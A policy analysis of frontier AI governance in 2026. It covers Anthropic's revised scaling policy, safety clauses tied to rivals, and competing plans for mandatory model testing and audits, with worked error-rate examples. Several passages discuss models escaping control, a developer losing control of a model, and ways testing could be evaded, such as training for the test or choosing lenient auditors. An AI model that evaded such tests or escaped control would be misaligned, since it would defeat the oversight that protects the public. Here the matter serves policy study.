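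Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could greatly speed up research, for example, it recommends that every developer make a strong case that even the most capable governments couldn't steal the model's weights and use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, complete logs of its critical development work, and published risk reports with outside review.

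Anthropic does still promise to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier can make such a case, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.

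That leaves out a close race with at least one careless competitor, the situation in which the Armstrong model predicts the most danger. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but this does not commit it to pausing.

### Competition or bad design

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a different main reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), where he says the change is "first and foremost" about learning from design flaws. The old policy based its targets on what would make the risk low, with little regard for what the company could achieve. At the next danger levels, Anthropic would have had to protect its model weights from state-backed hackers, and its leaders thought its models could plausibly reach those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without a pause that might last years, or something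 close to one. Staff could either pursue measures that were unlikely to succeed or make gradual improvements and hope that the models took longer to reach those levels.

The old policy also depended on a company knowing when a model had become dangerous. Anthropic switched on stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial and other work, it still couldn't show that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that a company that paused in this "grey zone" would seem to be raising a false alarm. Anthropic had a similar difficulty with AI that speeds up AI research. Two weeks before rewriting the policy, it said that ruling out the relevant threshold was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

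Karnofsky adds that the promise was never absolute. METR's original proposal for such policies let a developer carry on if its rivals' progress was too dangerous and it had tried everything else. But outsiders had good reason to think the promise was firmer. One commenter on the LessWrong version of Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees saying in almost every conversation that the policy was an explicit commitment and people should hold the company to it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments, but credited it with breaking the promise openly instead of quietly ignoring it later.

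Competition and bad design overlap as explanations. Karnofsky writes that a long pause might be a good idea if the rest of the industry would behave similarly, so part of the design flaw was that the policy bound only one company. Competition seems to explain why Anthropic wouldn't pause alone, and bad design wouldn't by itself explain why the company made its remaining promises to delay depend on competitors. But unreachable targets and inconclusive tests would cause trouble even in a law that bound everyone, and the old policy's bad design was already causing problems before anyone had to pause.

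Karnofsky doesn't think the industry is in a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a collective action problem, because some companies near the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. Any player in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same, but the point seems to be that these companies wouldn't want to slow down even if everyone else did. If that is right, companies can't solve the problem by exchanging promises, and a common rule would have to bind some of them against their will. Karnofsky accepts that regulators may conclude from the new policy that they can't leave safety to the companies, and agrees with that conclusion.

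A single company's promises can still achieve something. Karnofsky believes that the old policy made Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks aimed at chemical and biological weapons, because the public goal led many teams to cooperate. He helped create the policy, but his account is plausible. The goal was difficult but achievable, and Anthropic could pursue it without stopping work on its next model.

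### Clauses that depend on rivals

Other developers had tied their safety rules to competitors well before February 2026. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with safety frameworks compared their models' risks with those of rival models, explicitly or implicitly.

| Developer | What its framework allowed or considered in October 2025 |
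|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Adjusting safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
| **Anthropic** | Lowering safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| **Google DeepMind** | Adjusting security if public models with similar abilities have weaker security |
| **Meta** | Whether a catastrophe would be impossible without this particular model |
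| **Microsoft** | How much the model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| **Amazon** | How much the model adds to other public research and tools |

OpenAI attached the most conditions to adjusting its safety requirements in response to a rival. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

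The reasoning behind these clauses is sound in the narrow case where a terrorist can already get the same help from a rival's model, so a developer's own filter prevents very little. But Williams and colleagues point out that the terrorist may not know about the other model, or may get more help by using both. The reasoning is weaker still for accidents, since two models that each have a 1% chance of escaping control could together pose nearly twice the risk of one. Developers also struggle to judge their own safeguards, let alone a competitor's, and a company under pressure has an incentive to underrate its rival's safeguards.

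These clauses let the least careful developer set the standard for the others. Safety standards could drop quickly, or through many small steps that each look harmless, as happens in the Armstrong model when each team lowers its safety a little in response to the other. OpenAI's condition that it must stay stricter than the rival slows the decline but doesn't stop it, because the next developer can compare itself with OpenAI.

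Williams and colleagues also think that relaxing a safeguard could expose a company to legal liability. They compare the company to one of several asbestos mines that each failed to protect the same worker. Courts in some places would hold every mine liable, even though no single mine's precautions would have saved the worker.

SB 53 doesn't prevent this kind of relaxation. Each developer writes its own framework, so a developer that lowers its safeguards under a clause in that framework has arguably complied with the law. Europe's Code seems to let developers make comparisons with open models when deciding how well to guard their weights, but Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether they may do so for other safeguards. To work like the 0.9 minimum in the two-team race, a law would have to set a standard that developers must meet even when a rival lowers its safeguards.

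## Requiring tests and outside audits by law

No American frontier AI law sets a minimum level of safety for every developer. In the six weeks from 2 June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and two members of Congress all published plans to make outside checks compulsory, and Illinois enacted a law requiring them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Hassabis, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman basically agreed on a framework, including a body that could limit access to models it considered too dangerous. Their published plans differ more than that report suggests, and OpenAI's gives nobody the power to stop a release.

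### Five plans

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

The legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay is noticeably looser. Under it, a developer could apparently release a model before any outsider had examined it, whereas an airliner needs a certificate before it can carry passengers. The developer would have to "regularly engage" an independent evaluator, who would examine its models and review its latest six-monthly risk report. If the review found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards, an agency could act, but the framework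 offers lawmakers this power as only one of several options.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI test the most capable models before public release, once it has enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes, but the developer would decide and would publish both CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Private auditors would also check each large developer's compliance every year.

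In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily. Once the tests had proved reliable, any frontier model, American or foreign, open or closed, would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said he wanted the body running by the end of the year.

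The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), relies on private auditors licensed by CAISI. The auditors would judge whether a developer follows its own framework and whether its safeguards are adequate, with access to its staff, systems and unredacted records. The draft gives no one the power to hold back a release. It also sets no penalty for rejecting an auditor's recommendations, although CAISI's regulations could make some corrections compulsory. Its fines of up to $1 million a day are for failures such as not hiring an auditor, withholding access or misleading officials.

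Illinois's law is the narrowest of the five because the auditor applies the company's own framework. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the law made Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

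| | Who checks | Standard | Who decides on release | Timing | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Independent evaluator, perhaps later an agency | No significant risk of catastrophe in four areas | Developer, unless an agency or court intervenes | First evaluator within six months of enactment, then regularly | Fines, a ban on further releases, or limits on a model already in use |
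| **OpenAI** | CAISI | No pass mark | Developer | Before release, by a deadline set in law | Developer publishes the findings and its response |
| **Hassabis** | New body, funded mostly by industry | Tests updated perhaps every quarter | Developer at first, later the body | Up to 30 days before release | No release in the US, once passing is compulsory |
| **Obernolte and Trahan** | Private auditor with a federal licence | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk, and the developer follows its framework | Developer | Within a year of enactment, then every six months | Report to CAISI, which can refer violations for prosecution in the civil courts |
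| **Illinois** | Independent auditor | Developer's own framework and its disclosure duties | Developer | Every year from 2028 | Published summary, and a possible lawsuit over violations |

### Why Amodei went beyond transparency

In 2025 Amodei wanted disclosure laws, and Anthropic supported the ones in California and New York. He explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have made companies do useless work and still missed the real risks. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary policy. Amodei writes that if a company gives itself a rigid list of requirements, the ones that matter very little can easily take up 95% of its compliance effort. A law is much harder to rewrite than a company's own list. Disclosure was supposed to produce the evidence for a more precise law later, which is also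 the reasoning behind "trust but verify".

Amodei thinks the evidence now exists, mainly from Mythos, which is a strong argument for a compulsory test of hacking ability. The essay has much less evidence on the other dangers, though Amodei believes biological risks "may soon follow" and serious risks from autonomous AI may not be far behind. By his own earlier reasoning, a law should perhaps start with hacking and add the other tests as they become reliable. The counterargument is that legislation takes years, and he worries that policy is already at least a year behind the technology.

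### Whether strict rules protect large companies

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that the essay would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules "to lock in its own dominance". The suspicion is reasonable because fixed costs fall heavily on small firms.

Anthropic's rules would exempt most small companies, however. They would cover a developer only if it used more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

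A company would face the cost when it grew. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique that takes its title from OpenAI's plan, compares that plan's audits and tests to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches as it enters the frontier. The cost is unknown because OpenAI doesn't specify where the threshold would lie or who would pay. Hassabis's plan could be harder on small developers, because it would cover a company of any size whose model scored high enough on a benchmark. This makes sense for safety, since a small company's model can be as dangerous as Google's. If public money or a levy on large developers paid for the tests, a small company would lose time but little money.

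Large developers may have more to gain from helping to write the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers to measure how far AI is improving itself, using measurements the developers supply. Khan warns that whoever defines this measure also defines what counts as dangerous. A company that helps design a test can prepare its next model for it before competitors know what the test contains. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the industry's expertise, but wants it to publish its methods, have independent experts validate them and keep the final say over them.

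### What a legal test needs

A test that can keep a product off the market has to be much more precise than a voluntary one, because a judge may have to decide whether the company failed. A voluntary test can be useful even if the tester and the company disagree about what the result means.

A legal testing requirement first needs a measure that tracks the danger. Khan finds no agreed way to evaluate a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the science of evaluating loss of control and self-improving AI is even less mature.

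Someone then has to decide what result counts as a failure. Obernolte and Trahan would accept safeguards that ensured a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This standard is sensible in principle but very hard to apply. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The model is acceptable if the chance of a catastrophe is below 0.5%, so an auditor would have to distinguish a chance of 0.1% from one of 1% for an event that has never happened. The developer would also have a reason to exaggerate the benefits, because a more valuable model could be more dangerous and still pass.

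Qualified testers are scarce. Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation doesn't yet exist, and Khan sees no meaningful pool of auditors for frontier AI. The companies that signed the White House accord have nevertheless promised to hire auditors by the end of December. Khan asks why the work should go to private firms at all. Governments usually turn to private assessors when there are too many products for officials to check, but there are only about five frontier labs. However, Congress has given CAISI only $10 million a year. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would authorise $100 million a year for three years, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

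Under Anthropic's framework, an evaluator would comment publicly on whether a developer's redactions were appropriate, and readers should be able to reach much the same conclusion about risk from the public material alone. METR's heavily redacted October 2026 assessment of Anthropic does not seem to give readers enough to do that.

Testers also need to be independent, because a developer that picks and pays its own auditor has a reason to pick a lenient one. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping". Its suggested remedies include a shared industry fund to pay evaluators, official ratings of their work, and random assignment of the best ones to developers. These remedies matter a great deal under its plan, because one proposed limit would stop the agency from acting on its own view of a model's risk. If a lenient evaluator approved a dangerous model, the agency would have to show that the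 evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access.

Obernolte and Trahan would make CAISI revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. But they would also protect auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and nothing an auditor did in compliance with the rules could count as wilful misconduct. Few firms might accept the work without some protection, since a lawsuit could bankrupt them, but this much protection removes one of their best reasons to be careful.

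A law also has to specify what happens if the testers are late. Without a deadline, officials can block a model by doing nothing. OpenAI proposes automatic permission if the testers are late. Khan objects that the test would then be weakest when CAISI was overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead, which would still keep the developer from waiting indefinitely.

Anthropic gives the most attention to appeals. In one version, the agency would have to go to court for every remedy. It could impose a temporary restriction if a catastrophe seemed imminent, but the restriction would lapse if a court didn't uphold it within a set period. In another, the developer could challenge the agency's order through a fast-track review. Hassabis describes no appeal, even though his standards body could eventually shut a company out of the American market.

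The last requirement is to cover models that only the developer uses. A check just before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased model. OpenAI would have outside organisations assess internal models separately and periodically. Anthropic would include an internal model in its risk reports if it was substantially riskier than the released ones. Under the Obernolte–Trahan draft, CAISI could order an extra audit after a developer lost control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. Hassabis ties his review to release, so it would not cover a model while only its developer uses it.

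### Blocking safe models and passing dangerous ones

Any test that decides whether a model can be released will sometimes block a safe model and sometimes pass a dangerous one. Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones. If officials test 1,000 models, 20 of which are too dangerous to release, the test will block about 49 safe models and pass about 2 dangerous ones.

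| | Dangerous models | Safe models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blocked** | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| **Passed** | 2 | 931 | 933 |

Almost three-quarters of the blocked models are safe, even though the test is right about 95% of the time. Companies would have good reason to complain, but the test also cuts the number of dangerous releases from 20 to 2. Officials block about 2.7 safe models for every dangerous one they catch, so the test is worth having if releasing a dangerous model does more than 2.7 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. A model that could help kill thousands of people would easily meet that condition.

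A second test for models that fail the first would help the companies. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, the number of safe models blocked falls from 49 to about 2, but the number of dangerous models released rises from 2 to about 4. If the two tests tend to err on the same models, the second changes both numbers much less.

The result also depends on which models officials test. If 20% of the tested models were dangerous, the original test would block 180 dangerous models and 40 safe ones, so more than four-fifths of the blocked models would be dangerous. This is a good argument for testing only the most capable models, which are presumably more likely to be dangerous.

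Nobody knows the tests' real error rates, and regulators would learn them very slowly from experience. If regulators tested 50 models a year, 2% of the models were dangerous, and the tests missed 10% of those, they would test about one dangerous model a year and miss one about every ten years. Regulators could learn faster by giving testers models with a known, hidden flaw and counting how often the testers found it.

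### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly say that the standards aren't ready. Khan is especially worried that Congress could cancel state laws with a single clause, while CAISI would need years to develop the tests meant to replace them, leaving developers subject to neither in the meantime. Americans for Responsible Innovation would rule out preemption of frontier laws unless the federal system met minimum conditions, and Anthropic takes a similar position.

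Immature standards are a reason to delay setting a pass mark, but outsiders can examine models and report what they find without one. OpenAI and Hassabis would both start with something less than compulsory tests and add them later. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio sees the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wants "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. Neither OpenAI nor Hassabis gives a date, so the voluntary stage could last indefinitely. By contrast, the audit rules in the Obernolte–Trahan draft expire after three years, and the first audits may take a year to arrive, so each developer might face only four or five audits.

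Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, is a particular concern for Hassabis's plan because the industry would pay for most of it. FINRA's record is discouraging. In the first year that it could label risky brokerages "restricted", it labelled none, although the consultancy SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG isn't neutral, since it advises firms that bring and fight securities cases. But Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, said that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply.

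Government testers can be captured too, since they depend on developers for models and expertise and may want to work for them later. Americans for Responsible Innovation would let private assessors take over gradually, if the government approved them and could always step in when they failed. This gives the public two chances to catch a bad decision, though it doesn't help if the same companies influence both the assessors and the government.

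In June, two days after Amodei called for a power to block releases, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That made political misuse much easier to imagine, and it might make people reluctant to give officials another such power. Anthropic would limit the new power to four risks, require equal treatment of models with similar capabilities, and let developers go to court. Those safeguards are much better than anything Anthropic had in June, but officials could avoid them by using export controls again unless Congress made the new law the only way to withdraw a model over these risks.

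A pass could also make people careless. In the example above, the test cuts dangerous releases by 90%, so carelessness would have to make each remaining one ten times as harmful to cancel the benefit. But if the test caught only 20% of dangerous models, 16 of the 20 would still get through, and a 25% increase in the harm from each would cancel the benefit. The objection is therefore much stronger against a weak test than a good one. Anthropic and OpenAI both reject blanket legal protection for companies that comply. Without that protection, developers would still have a reason to be careful after passing.

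### The three instruments compared

The comparison below assumes that a mandatory test covers every model above some threshold and that a regulator or court can act on the result. OpenAI's plan does not let a regulator or court act on the result, so in that respect it is closer to the middle column.

| | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary testing | Mandatory testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Information gained** | What the developer has found and how it describes it | What outsiders find in the models they receive | What outsiders find in every covered model |
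| **Who can act on it** | Customers and the public, and a court if the developer breaks its own rules | Mainly the developer | The developer, and a regulator or court |
| **Delay** | Almost none | Up to 30 days of government access under the June 2026 order | As long as the law allows, and open-ended without a deadline |
| **Cost** | Small for a large developer | Mostly the testers' staff and computing | More testers, plus lost sales when they block a safe model |
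| **Room for evasion** | Vague promises and tests that nobody runs | Withholding a model or submitting it late | Training for the test, choosing a lenient auditor, or keeping a model in-house if the law covers only releases |
| **Abuse of power** | Little scope | Considerable, if officials can punish a refusal by other means | Considerable, but courts and published criteria can limit it |
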